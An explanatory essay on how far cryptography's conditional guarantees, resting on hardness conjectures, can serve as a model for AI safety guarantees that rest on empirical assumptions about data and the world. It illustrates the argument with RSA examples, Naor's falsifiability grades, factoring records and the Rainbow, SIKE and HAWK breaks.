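# Why assumptions about data and the world differ from cryptographic hardness conjectures

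## The proposal to rest AI safety on conjectures, and the objection to it

Cryptography is the branch of computer science that designs methods for keeping information secret and confirming who sent it. Most encryption in daily use relies on unproven mathematics. A typical scheme is safe only if there is no fast way to solve a particular problem, such as recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A hardness conjecture is the unproven mathematical claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem, except with negligible probability. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) explain that every practical encryption scheme depends on such conjectures because nobody yet has the tools to rule out efficient algorithms for the problems that cryptography uses.

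Cryptographers prove conditional guarantees, which are theorems of the form "if assumption A holds, the system has property S". Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want theorems of the same form about machines that learn. The objection is that the two kinds of theorem deserve different amounts of trust. A theorem about a learning system usually needs an empirical assumption, a claim whose truth depends on facts about data, people, equipment or surroundings.

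### What a reduction does

A cryptographic guarantee is proved by a reduction, which shows that any method of breaking the system would also give a method of solving the problem assumed hard. Suppose someone had an efficient program that reads encrypted messages without the key. The cryptographer need not know how it works. She writes a second program that converts an instance of the hard problem into an encrypted message, runs the code-breaking program on it, and converts the output into a solution. If these conversions are efficient, the two programs together solve the hard problem efficiently. That would contradict the conjecture, so if the conjecture is true, no such code-breaking program exists.

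This argument concentrates the doubt in the conjecture, which mathematicians can study without thinking about encryption, but it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. A few conjectures can then support many systems. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the slides of a course at MIT, give a chain that starts from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. If one-way functions exist, so do generators of numbers that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Those generators can be used to build random-looking functions, which can be used to build encryption, message authentication and watermarking. A successful attack on anything at the end of the chain is also an attack on the assumption at its start. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a win-win, since either the scheme is secure or somebody has broken the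 assumption and learned something new about a basic problem.

The guarantee applies only to attacks covered by the theorem's definition of security, and real attackers have sometimes succeeded with attacks outside it.

### What changes when the system learns

A learning system's behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote. In the simplest setting, the training algorithm receives pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), such as medical scans and their correct diagnoses, drawn from a probability distribution D. It returns a function h, the trained model. The goal is for h(x) to equal y with high probability on a new pair (x, y) drawn from D.

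Developers use people's judgements where no list of correct answers exists. Spelda and Stritecky trace the current methods to 2017 experiments in which Christiano and colleagues collected human preferences between courses of action that an agent might take in a simulated world. A program used these preferences to learn a reward function, which is a formula that scores behaviour, and the agent then learned to score well on it.

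A deployed model is used on patients or requests that nobody had seen when training ended. Theory offers some guarantees for these new cases. Judson and Feigenbaum mention that a developer can choose the accuracy and confidence she wants and compute how many training examples the theory requires. But these standard guarantees apply to new examples from D, the training distribution. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan ask their students the harder question of what can be guaranteed when the data in use differ, perhaps arbitrarily, from the training data. Any answer needs an assumption about how far the two differ, which the proof cannot supply.

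### The proposal

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a programme for building a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to construct models in which they can prove that an AI design is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people intend for it, or can at least form "rigorous and strongly supported conjectures", as in cryptography. Kosoy expects this to narrow the uncertainty to whether the model's assumptions hold. She prefers that to relying on a string of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or might hide an assumption that nobody stated clearly. She thinks experiments alone are not enough, because without theory it is very hard to know how far a result carries over to new domains or larger systems.

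Kosoy notes that a provably secure protocol does not protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. She says researchers would likewise have to check very carefully that the assumptions hold in the actual implementation, perhaps with help from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. Her proposal can therefore go wrong in two ways. A conjecture about the model may be false, which is a question for mathematicians, or the model may misdescribe the machine and the people around it, which mathematics cannot reveal. Cryptography's good record with hardness conjectures is evidence about the first kind of mistake, but much weaker evidence about the second.

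Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan put a similar proposal to their students in February 2026. The cryptographer's recipe is to define a task, model the adversary, define what counts as secure, build a solution and prove it secure if an assumption holds. Their proposal keeps these steps but replaces "secure" with "trustworthy". They list the assumptions that certain computations are hard, that not everyone colludes and that some hardware deserves trust. The recipe carries over to privacy almost unchanged. Several hospitals could train a model on encrypted records, and the secrecy of the records would depend on the difficulty of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong equations (the "learning with errors" problem) and on the honesty of the people who hold shares of the decryption key.

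Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are more cautious in their slides about accuracy and alignment. Even a proof that a developer ran a stated training procedure on stated data would not by itself show that the resulting model is accurate, robust, aligned or fair. One difficulty of alignment they list is formalising "doing what humans want" so that the definition stays stable when a system optimises for it. Without such a definition, nobody can write down the property S that the theorem is meant to guarantee.

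Researchers could try to avoid unproven assumptions altogether, but the resulting algorithms are usually slow. Kosoy's agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and picks the actions with the best expected result. AIXI is optimal by definition, on average over those hypotheses, but no computer can run it. Resource-limited versions are typically computable but still far too slow. A safety theorem about such an agent would not protect anyone, because the agent could not be built. A conditional guarantee is more attractive because it can apply to a program that runs.

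Kosoy also reports that the known proofs that an efficient agent behaves near-optimally assume an environment without traps, meaning changes that the agent cannot reverse. She calls this assumption obviously untrue of the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. Without it, even approximating the best policy becomes NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient general method exists. Learning theorists therefore often have to assume something about the world to get efficient algorithms, whereas cryptographers rely on a conjecture about computation.

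### The objection

Nobody seems to have published the objection whole. Pieced together from arguments that different authors have made separately, it has four premises:

1. A hardness conjecture is a mathematical statement, and its truth does not vary with time or place. An empirical assumption can be true today and false tomorrow.
2. Anyone can try to refute a hardness conjecture. Few people have the access they would need to test an empirical assumption about a particular AI system.
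3. When someone refutes a hardness conjecture, others can recognise the success at once. An empirical assumption can fail without anyone noticing.
4. Surviving attack therefore gives good reason to trust a hardness conjecture, and much less reason to trust an empirical assumption.

The conclusion is that "safe if the conjecture holds" means less in machine learning than it does in cryptography.

Judson and Feigenbaum come nearest to the whole argument, although their subject is the governance of computing in general. They call an assumption self-supporting when people can state and judge it without reference to how it is used. Hardness conjectures qualify, so if someone found a use for one in machine learning, all the confidence it had earned in cryptography would carry over. By contrast, people can judge a modelling assumption only in the setting where the system operates. Judson and Feigenbaum's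 examples include the assumptions that bidders in an auction are rational and that the data are sufficient to model an environment, and they hold that nobody can argue that such an assumption is valid in general. Goldwasser set much the same standard in an OpenAI Forum talk, saying that by an assumption she means something "very crystal clear, which is independent of the problem at hand". The claim that next year's patients will resemble last year's does not meet that standard.

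However, the distinction that Judson and Feigenbaum draw does not quite fit the objection. They treat the assumption that an aircraft's sensor measures correctly as self-supporting. That assumption is empirical and can become false if the sensor breaks, but an engineer can test the sensor without connecting it to the rest of the aircraft. Assumptions about training data and human feedback are awkward because they are both empirical and inseparable from the setting in which the system is used. Much of the objection would not apply to a safety argument whose only empirical assumptions concern parts that can be tested separately.

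Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a related complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking only for himself. He criticizes a scheme in which a program proves an AI system safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", he says, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Kosoy accepts that the checking remains to be done, so the dispute is over whether moving the problem helps. A cryptographic reduction also moves a problem, and this helps because it leaves a narrow problem that many people have already studied. A proof about an AI system would help in the same way if its assumptions were easier to judge than the safety of the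 system itself, and the objection is that they may not be.

Cryptographers customarily publish their designs and keep only the keys secret. Judson and Feigenbaum observe that machine-learning companies increasingly keep the details of their models private, and they cite GPT-4, for which OpenAI withheld much of the architecture, the settings and the overall method. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan leave open whether outside verifiers will see the algorithm, or any historical data to check it against. The part of the objection about access describes business practice more than the nature of empirical claims, since a company could publish its data or admit outside testers. Even then, some evidence would be unavailable, because nobody can inspect today the inputs that a system will receive next year.

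The failure of a cryptographic hardness conjecture becomes obvious only once someone shows a result. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, but a government that had found a fast factoring method might keep it secret. In machine learning, even the people directly involved may miss a failure. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a model with 99 per cent accuracy on its test data, and a person who wants to know whether its diagnosis from their own medical file is right. If the training data left out that person's group, a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a right one.

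Judson and Feigenbaum are less pessimistic than the objection might suggest. They hold that engineers and scientists can show most of the relevant physical assumptions to be invalid through thorough empirical work. They apply their harsher verdict, that no technical finding could show a choice to be wrong, mainly to heuristic models and to settings such as how much accuracy to trade for robustness. It is fair to object that the failure of an empirical assumption is easy to miss, but it would go too far to say that nobody could find it.

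The step from these contrasts to a conclusion about trust relies on the unstated principle that an assumption's survival counts as evidence only to the extent that someone would probably have exposed the assumption if it were false. Suppose that a true assumption always survives, and that d is the probability that critics would have exposed a false one by now. By Bayes' rule, survival then multiplies the odds in the assumption's favour by 1/(1 − d). If the assumption starts at even odds and d is 0.9, survival raises the odds to ten to one, a probability of about 91 per cent. If d is 0.2, the odds rise only to five to four, or about 56 per cent. Poor access and silent failure both lower d. Change over time reduces confidence separately, because an assumption that held during testing may no longer hold in use. A one-in-ten chance of this would lower the 56 per cent to 50. These figures are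 only illustrative, but they show that the objection is a matter of degree. A developer who opened a system to many outside testers and watched closely for failures would raise d and narrow the gap with cryptography.

Cryptography also relies on empirical assumptions. Judson and Feigenbaum remark that hardness conjectures are of interest only because of a modelling assumption about how capable attackers are. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay on unexamined assumptions, points out that most cryptographic guarantees assume the attacker is limited to polynomial-time computation, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The essay also raises the question of what happens to this style of reasoning when no such bound is available, as may be the case in alignment. So guarantees in both fields combine mathematical and empirical assumptions,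 and the permanence claimed for cryptography in premise 1 applies only to the mathematical ones.

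## What a hardness conjecture says

The mathematical part of a cryptographic guarantee is short enough to write out in full. Take the conjecture that factoring is hard. An instance generator picks two primes p and q at random, each n binary digits long, and publishes their product N. The conjecture is that for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm A there is a negligible function negl such that, for every n,

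Pr[A(N) = {p, q}] ≤ negl(n).

The probability covers the generator's random choices and any that A makes.

Cryptographers call n the security parameter. The user sets it, and raising it adds a little to her own computation but should add far more to an attacker's. Since p and q have n binary digits each, N has about 2n, so a "2048-bit key" corresponds to n = 1024.

"Efficient" formally means "probabilistic polynomial-time", which means that the algorithm may toss coins and its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. The conjecture covers every such algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet, so no number of failed attempts can prove it. It applies only to ordinary computers. Peter Shor's algorithm would factor in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer. Building that computer would not refute the conjecture, but the conjecture would no longer be useful for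 protecting secrets.

A function is negligible if it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but n⁻¹⁰ is not. A hardness conjecture has to allow for some small chance of success, because A can always guess. An attacker who succeeds once in n¹⁰ attempts can make n¹⁰ attempts and still count as efficient, whereas if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, polynomially many attempts also have a negligible chance overall.

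### A small RSA example

RSA, the encryption scheme of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, uses these primes. Suppose n = 5 and the generator picks 17 and 23, so N = 391. The user publishes 391 and keeps the primes secret. To send her the message 10, someone cubes 10 and takes the remainder after dividing by 391. Since 1000 = 2 × 391 + 218, the encrypted message is 218.

To read it, she computes (17 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 352 and looks for a number d such that 3d leaves remainder 1 when divided by 352. She finds d = 235, because 3 × 235 = 705 = 2 × 352 + 1. She raises 218 to the power 235, again keeping only the remainder modulo 391, and gets back 10. This takes twelve multiplications by repeated squaring.

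An eavesdropper sees 391, the exponent 3 and the encrypted message 218. If she also knew the number 352, she could decrypt the message and find the primes p and q. Corrigan-Gibbs (2023) explains how to find the primes from 352 in *Open questions*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The sum p + q equals 391 − 352 + 1 = 40, so the primes are the two solutions of x² − 40x + 391 = 0, which are 17 and 23.

Anyone can find the factors of 391 by trying small primes until one divides it. For a 2048-bit key, the smaller prime has about 308 decimal digits, so trying candidates in turn is hopeless. Checking an answer stays easy at any size. One multiplication confirms that 391 = 17 × 23, and one multiplication of two 308-digit numbers checks a proposed factorization of the large key. Fast tests can also confirm that both factors are prime.

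Factoring N is one way to break RSA, but nobody knows whether it is the only way. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that taking square roots modulo N is provably as hard as factoring N, but that it is an open question whether the same is true of cube roots, which the eavesdropper needs to compute. The security of RSA therefore depends on a separate conjecture, which could be false even if factoring is hard.

### Who chooses the problems

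Most mathematical discussion of hard problems concerns the worst case. The conjecture P ≠ NP implies that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method that works on every instance. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that cryptography needs much more than this. A problem with a few hard instances is no use if the user's key is probably one of the easy ones. The user needs a problem that is hard on most inputs, and must be able to produce an instance together with its solution. The factoring generator does this by starting with the primes and multiplying them, so the user never has to factor anything.

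Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, puts this in general form. A sampler is an efficient program that tosses coins and outputs a problem x with a solution y. The resulting "planted" problem is hard if no efficient algorithm, given x alone, finds a valid solution at least nine times in ten. Any hard planted problem yields a one-way function. Let F take the sampler's coin tosses as input and return the problem x that they produce. Someone who could invert F would recover coin tosses that lead to x, run the sampler again on those tosses, and read off a solution. (This argument gives a function that is only somewhat hard to invert, but cryptographers have a standard method for strengthening it.)

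How hard it is to factor a number depends heavily on the sampler. Half of all whole numbers are even, so if a generator published a random whole number, it would be divisible by 2 half the time. The survey *Lattice-based Cryptography* points out that designers have to avoid numbers with small factors, but there may be other numbers they should avoid and don't yet know about. If someone discovered that a certain kind of prime made N easy to factor, designers could rewrite the generator to skip such primes.

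"Hard on average" in cryptography thus means hard on average over the problems generated by a published procedure that the user runs on her own machine. If the machine's random numbers are really random, neither an attacker nor nature can influence which primes come out. When a hospital trains a diagnostic model, by contrast, the distribution D in a theorem about learning stands for whatever process brings patients to the hospital. Nobody wrote that process down or can rewrite it when some patients turn out to be harder to diagnose than others.

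### When the average case is as hard as the worst

For some problems, cryptographers can also prove that a random instance is as hard as any other. The discrete logarithm problem is the standard example. Given a prime p, a base g and a number h that is a power of g modulo p, the task is to find an exponent i for which gⁱ leaves remainder h when divided by p.

*Lattice Cryptography* (Micciancio, 2015) gives a method for disguising any instance as a random one. Suppose the modulus is 23, the base is 2 and the target is 13. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so adding a multiple of 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result.

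1. Pick two random numbers a and b between 1 and 10, say a = 3 and b = 5.
2. Replace the base 2 by 2³ = 8, and replace the target 13 by 13 raised to the power ab = 15, which leaves remainder 18.
3. Solve the new problem. Since 8² = 64 = 2 × 23 + 18, the exponent is 2.
4. Undo the disguise. The new exponent equals the old one times b, modulo 11, so the old exponent times 5 must leave remainder 2 when divided by 11. That makes it 7, and indeed 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13.

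The disguised base and target are random whatever the original pair was (leaving aside the trivial target 1). Someone with a program that solved only one random instance in a hundred could therefore keep disguising the instance she cared about, and the program would succeed after about a hundred attempts on average. Cryptographers call this random self-reducibility. It rules out the possibility that most instances are easy and only a few are hard. It does not help with choosing the modulus, because the disguise changes only the base and the target. Micciancio ends his example with the question of how to choose the group in which the calculation takes place.

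Lattice problems avoid much of that difficulty. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical task is to find a grid point unusually close to the origin. Starting with Miklós Ajtai in 1996, researchers found ways to generate random problems that are tied to lattices. Anyone who could solve these random problems could also solve certain lattice problems on every lattice. Oded Regev later introduced the learning-with-errors problem (the one with many slightly wrong equations), and he writes in *The Learning with Errors Problem* that its "main claim to fame" is being as hard as worst-case lattice problems. *Lattice-based Cryptography* adds that breaking a cryptographic scheme built this way, even with small probability, would be enough to solve any instance of the lattice problem.

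The assumption needed is therefore weaker. A designer who relies on factoring has to assume that her generator's typical output is hard to factor, while one who relies on lattices only has to assume that no efficient algorithm succeeds on every lattice. The theorem then implies that typical instances are hard too. But nobody has proved that the worst case is hard. Another survey of the same name, *Lattice-based Cryptography*, notes that finding approximate solutions within a factor of more than about √(n/log n), where n is now the number of dimensions, is not NP-hard unless a standard belief in complexity theory is wrong. So a proof of P ≠ NP would probably not show that the worst case is hard.

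Machine learning has no general counterpart to these reductions. In medical diagnosis, for example, a counterpart would have to turn any patient's case into a random case whose correct diagnosis revealed the original patient's. A model that does well on average could then be made to do well on every patient. Illnesses lack the structure that makes this possible for discrete logarithms, where multiplying exponents links every instance to every other.

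### What a 2048-bit key costs to break

The conjecture as stated above is asymptotic. It describes how difficulty grows as n increases, so it doesn't imply anything about a key of one particular size. An algorithm that factored an m-bit number in m¹⁰⁰ steps would refute the conjecture, yet on a 2048-bit key it would need 2¹¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many to carry out. The conjecture could also be true while a program broke every key now in use, as long as the program became hopelessly slow on much longer ones.

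Estimates of running time show how wide this gap can be. Corrigan-Gibbs puts the running time of the best factoring algorithms on an m-bit number at roughly 2^(m^(1/3)). For a 2048-bit key, that is about 6,600 steps, which any laptop would finish instantly. The shorthand omits a constant and some logarithmic terms. These don't affect whether the growth is polynomial, but the safety of a given key depends on them. The number field sieve is the fastest known method for factoring a large number N, and its running time is usually estimated as exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)). For the same key, this is about 10³⁵ steps, and even this formula has an error term that is certain to approach zero only as N grows.

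In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor instead states the conjecture with explicit quantities. Factoring is (n, t, ε)-hard if no algorithm that runs for at most t steps finds the primes with probability above ε. For fixed values of n, t and ε, this is still a mathematical statement, but it doesn't settle whether an attacker can run t steps. In his essay *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldreich observes that a practical assumption "goes far beyond the theoretical assumption", because it fixes a security parameter and refers to actual computing resources and their cost at a specific time. A bank that uses 2048-bit keys depends on a practical assumption, and cheaper chips can make that assumption false even if nobody learns anything new about factoring.

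Governments have exploited this difference. Judson and Feigenbaum recount that in the 1990s the United States permitted the export of strong cipher designs only with keys too short to withstand attack. The exported products were insecure even though the restriction did not affect the hardness conjectures or the reductions.

### Judging an assumption apart from its use

Naor opens his paper with a story about two cryptographers. Alice has designed a new signature scheme, and Bob asks what it assumes. She answers that it assumes that two new functions, combined, resist forgery even by someone who has seen many signatures. Bob wonders whether this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure. If it doesn't, the proof of security is circular, even if every step is correct.

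Judson and Feigenbaum have a test that would catch some of these cases. An assumption passes if it is self-supporting, meaning that people can judge it apart from its use, and concrete, meaning that it has the form "this object has property P" rather than just "some object has property P". The claim that factoring is hard for a given generator is concrete, but the claim that one-way functions exist is not, because an engineer who accepted it still wouldn't know which function to use.

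They take the distinction between concrete and generic assumptions from Goldwasser and Kalai, who worried that the lack of standards for accepting an assumption could damage cryptography's credibility. Cryptographers had been proposing many new assumptions, often complicated to define and hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Goldwasser and Kalai wanted hardness assumptions to be independent of the constructions built on them. Cryptography's reputation for clean foundations depends partly on this kind of scrutiny, since a designer can state a conditional guarantee that assumes nearly everything she wants to prove.

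As the example of the aircraft sensor showed, a self-supporting assumption need not be mathematical. The table combines the two distinctions.

| | Self-supporting | Modelling |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical** | Factoring is hard for a given instance generator | (empty) |
| **Empirical** | A flight sensor measures correctly | The training data are sufficient to model the environment |

The top right cell is empty because the truth of a mathematical statement doesn't depend on the setting in which it is used. The closest candidate is the assumption that attackers are limited to probabilistic polynomial time, which Judson and Feigenbaum class as a modelling assumption. Although it is written in mathematical language, it is an empirical claim about what real attackers can do, so it belongs in the bottom right cell with the claim about data.

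That leaves three kinds of assumption, rather than the two in the objection. The objection applies most strongly to the kind in the bottom right cell.

### Naor's grades of falsifiability

Naor distinguishes good assumptions from bad ones by how someone could show them to be false. The designer publishes a puzzle as a challenge, and others must be able to check any solution. If the assumption is false, somebody must be able to solve the puzzle almost every time, and anyone who can solve it must thereby be able to break the assumption.

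Naor grades assumptions on a three-level scale, mainly according to how much work the checking takes. The assumption that factoring is hard gets the best grade, "efficiently falsifiable". Its public challenge consists of a random hash function, which scrambles a long number into a shorter string, and a target string. A solver must give the factors of any suitable N whose hash equals the target. Publishing a single random N would be simpler, but it could fail to expose a false assumption. Suppose one product in a trillion is easy to factor, and a designer needs the chance of a break to be smaller than that. The assumption is then false for that designer, but a single random N would almost certainly be one of the hard ones, so the challenge wouldn't reveal the problem. With the hash, vast numbers of N qualify, so a solver who knows how to factor the rare easy ones can search for one among them,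 while the published challenge stays short.

This trick does not seem to work for RSA, which Naor grades as plain "falsifiable". The designer must instead publish about 1/ε separate puzzles (a trillion, if ε is one in a trillion) and accept a solution to any of them. In the lowest grade, "somewhat falsifiable", the checker may have to run the challenger's program to see whether it succeeds. Most claims that a signature scheme is secure get this grade, because the definition lets an attacker request signatures on messages of its choice before attempting a forgery, and a fixed puzzle can't reproduce that exchange. Naor finds a security proof most interesting when it derives a claim with a poor grade from an assumption with a better one.

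Some of the most widely used cryptography does badly by this standard. Block ciphers such as AES, which encrypt data in chunks of fixed size, are several orders of magnitude faster than schemes that rest on factoring. But Naor remarks that block ciphers don't seem to yield any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure", which is Alice's position in his story. He calls finding a fast block cipher with a short, meaningful challenge the most outstanding problem raised by his approach. People trust AES for reasons other than a reduction to a separately studied problem.

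One family of assumptions receives no grade. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is an example. Suppose a base g and the value h = gˣ are public, and the exponent x is secret. Anyone can produce a pair of the form (gᶻ, hᶻ) by choosing z and computing both powers. The assumption is that there is essentially no other method, so whoever produces such a pair must know z. Formally, for every efficient program that outputs such pairs, another efficient program, called the extractor, outputs the same pairs together with z.

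This assumption is hard to refute because it has the form "for every program, there is an extractor". Someone can refute the factoring conjecture by exhibiting factors. To refute this assumption, she would have to exhibit a program and show that no extractor for it exists. Producing many valid pairs would not show this, because there might be an extractor that nobody has found. A public challenge of the kind Naor describes therefore seems impossible, even in the lowest grade. These assumptions are still used in practice. Judson and Feigenbaum mention cryptocurrency and program-verification designs that depend on them.

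Judson and Feigenbaum reply that such an assumption is still either true or false, and that a mathematician can refute it by reasoning about programs even where no program can demonstrate the failure. They consider this enough for their purposes. Bellare and Palacio (2004) refuted one member of the family this way in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*. Hada and Tanaka had used that assumption to build short protocols by which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The refutation made their results vacuous, and Bellare and Palacio recovered them under a modified assumption. Such a refutation must assume that discrete logarithms are hard, because if they were easy, an extractor could simply compute z. The exception therefore weakens the claim that anyone can expose a false conjecture by solving a puzzle, but anyone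 who can find a proof can still refute the conjecture.

Naor also asked for assumptions about hardware and human abilities that could be falsified in the way computational ones can. He noted that attackers exploit the power consumption and timing of physical devices, and that people often call the human user the weakest link in a system. Corrigan-Gibbs describes an example, a protocol by Nick Hopper and Manuel Blum that lets a person prove who she is with pencil and paper. She shares a secret string of about 4,096 zeros and ones with the other party. For each random string she receives, she counts the places where both strings have a one and says whether the count is odd or even, deliberately answering wrongly about one time in ten. After a thousand rounds, the other party accepts her if at least 80 per cent of her answers were right. The protection against eavesdroppers rests on a well-studied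 hardness conjecture about noisy equations. Corrigan-Gibbs doubts whether anyone could carry out the protocol by hand, and settling that would require watching people try it with all four million digits.

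## How a hardness conjecture earns trust

Nobody can prove that factoring is hard, so confidence in the conjecture comes from failed attempts to factor quickly. These failures are the strongest evidence when the conjecture is public, new instances are easy to generate, anyone can check a success with little effort, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Under these conditions, many people can try and have little reason to stop. This raises d, the probability that critics would have exposed a false assumption by now.

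Factoring meets all four conditions. The conjecture takes one line to state. A laptop can generate a new 2048-bit number to factor almost instantly, or a much shorter one for practice, so attackers can measure how the difficulty grows with length. One multiplication checks an answer. A failed attack wastes only the attacker's time, whereas a hospital that tested a diagnostic model by trial and error would put its patients at risk.

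A successful attack can do harm if people already rely on the scheme, so cryptographers try to attract attacks early. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses new standards through public competitions that last for years. Several of the cases below come from its search for schemes that would resist quantum computers.

### Half a century of factoring

In 1977, RSA's inventors publicly challenged anyone to decrypt a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. About 600 volunteers using some 1,600 machines solved it in 1994 after six months of computing. In March 1991, RSA Laboratories published a list of further numbers to factor. The smallest, with 100 digits, was factored two weeks later. The company later offered prizes of up to $200,000, the largest for a 2048-bit number that nobody has factored.

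The list *Integer Factoring Records* shows the progress since then. The record for general-purpose methods was 174 digits in December 2003, 200 in May 2005, 232 in December 2009, 240 in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. The same team set the last two records, using about 1,000 core-years for 240 digits and 2,700 for 250 (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). The running-time formula for the number field sieve predicts that those ten extra digits multiply the work by about 2.7, which matches the team's figures.

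On 3 September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu extended the record to 260 digits, or 862 bits. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, he posted a string of 130 digits on X followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Readers could check the claim without knowing his method. Cook's *New RSA number factored* printed both primes the same day. They end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, which has the same last three digits as RSA-260. A computer can check the rest just as easily. By the next day Gudipati (2026) had entered the larger factor in an online database of primes as *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Lu estimated that the work would take a single graphics processor about 4,900 days and cost roughly $400,000 at market prices, although he used spare computing time.

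Cook estimates that a 2048-bit key would take around ten billion times as much work. Such estimates depend on factoring records. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor the 250-digit number, said in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that researchers need regular records to update their key-size recommendations.

Successful factorizations can therefore increase trust in longer keys, because they show that people understand how much computation the best known method needs. The record has grown by 86 digits in just under 23 years. At that pace it would reach the 617 digits of a 2048-bit number in about 2120. But the trend reflects known algorithms running on improving machines, and someone who discovered a much better algorithm could suddenly factor far longer numbers than the trend suggests.

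### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of NIST's candidates were broken in 2022. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme that had been public since 2005 and had reached the final round. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and forging a signature means solving the system. The signer can solve it because she built the equations in layers, which the public key disguises. In February 2022 Ward Beullens found a way to exploit the layers. His program recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed size in about 53 hours on a laptop, and he released the code so others could check the break themselves.

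SIKE relied on a problem about elliptic curves that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed for cryptography in 2011. Two people each take a secret route through a large network of curves and arrive at a shared result. To make the routes fit together, each person also publishes where their route sends certain points. NIST advanced SIKE to a further round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this published information to recover a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core. Their program also took only minutes to solve a smaller instance for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

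The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem let Castryck and Decru test a guess about one step of the secret route without knowing the rest, so they could reconstruct the route one step at a time. It was 14 years old when the scheme appeared, and for another 11 years nobody publicly connected the two. After Castryck and Decru did so and released their code, other researchers reproduced the attack within days.

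Neither break solved the general problem behind its scheme. As far as anyone knows, it is still hard to solve random systems of quadratic equations, or to find a route between two elliptic curves without being given the extra points. The conjectures that failed were about narrower problems, with structure that the designers had added so that the schemes would work or run efficiently. Years of failure to solve a general problem are therefore weak evidence that a special version of it is hard.

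### Attacks that nobody could run

Anyone could check these breaks by running a program. In April 2024, however, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University announced a quantum attack that no existing machine could run. The algorithm would have solved some versions of the learning-with-errors problem in polynomial time. That problem had resisted attack for 19 years, and NIST was about to publish standards based on close relatives of it. Chen's algorithm would not have broken those standards, but it would have greatly weakened confidence in them. Specialists had to check the argument line by line, and within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in the same step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

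In August 2026, Daniel Simon similarly claimed that a quantum algorithm would solve the dihedral coset problem, which is closely linked to lattice problems. The Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describes about a week of alarm. Readers found mistakes in two of Simon's lemmas. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then proved that his algorithm does not solve the problem, though another fast quantum algorithm might.

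An experiment can sometimes replace a close reading of the paper. In June 2026 Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme in NIST's current competition. They conjectured that it would recover a secret key in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions about numbers held. Saarinen spent two days implementing much of the attack with the help of language models, as he describes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). The attack repeats a random attempt until one succeeds, so it is fast only if the number of attempts grows slowly with size. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts passed the tests. At size 16 none of 51 did, but 51 attempts are too few to show much. However, a quantity that governs the chance of success had risen from 242 to 87,330, far faster than the paper's assumptions allowed. Saarinen published his objection ten days after the paper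 appeared, and Ling later accepted that one of the assumptions was wrong.

Only some attacks on a hardness conjecture are easy to check. If an attack is a program that outputs secret keys, anyone can run it to confirm that it works. For a quantum algorithm, or an attack that requires too much computation to carry out, the evidence is a mathematical argument that a few specialists must read, and the argument can overstate or understate the attack's power.

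### What language models found in 2026

When Saarinen published his objection, HAWK's designers already knew of a different attack. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had found it with the language model Claude Mythos Preview, and the company had shared it with the designers in June. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the attack public on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, less than four years after publishing it.

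The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but nobody had established whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Mythos worked on the question together, and one abandoned the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

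For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. This refuted the designers' claims about particular key sizes, but not the asymptotic conjecture, because the attack still takes exponential time. The designers would have had to double the key size to restore the security, and small keys were one of HAWK's main attractions. The attack was easy to confirm because it runs from start to finish.

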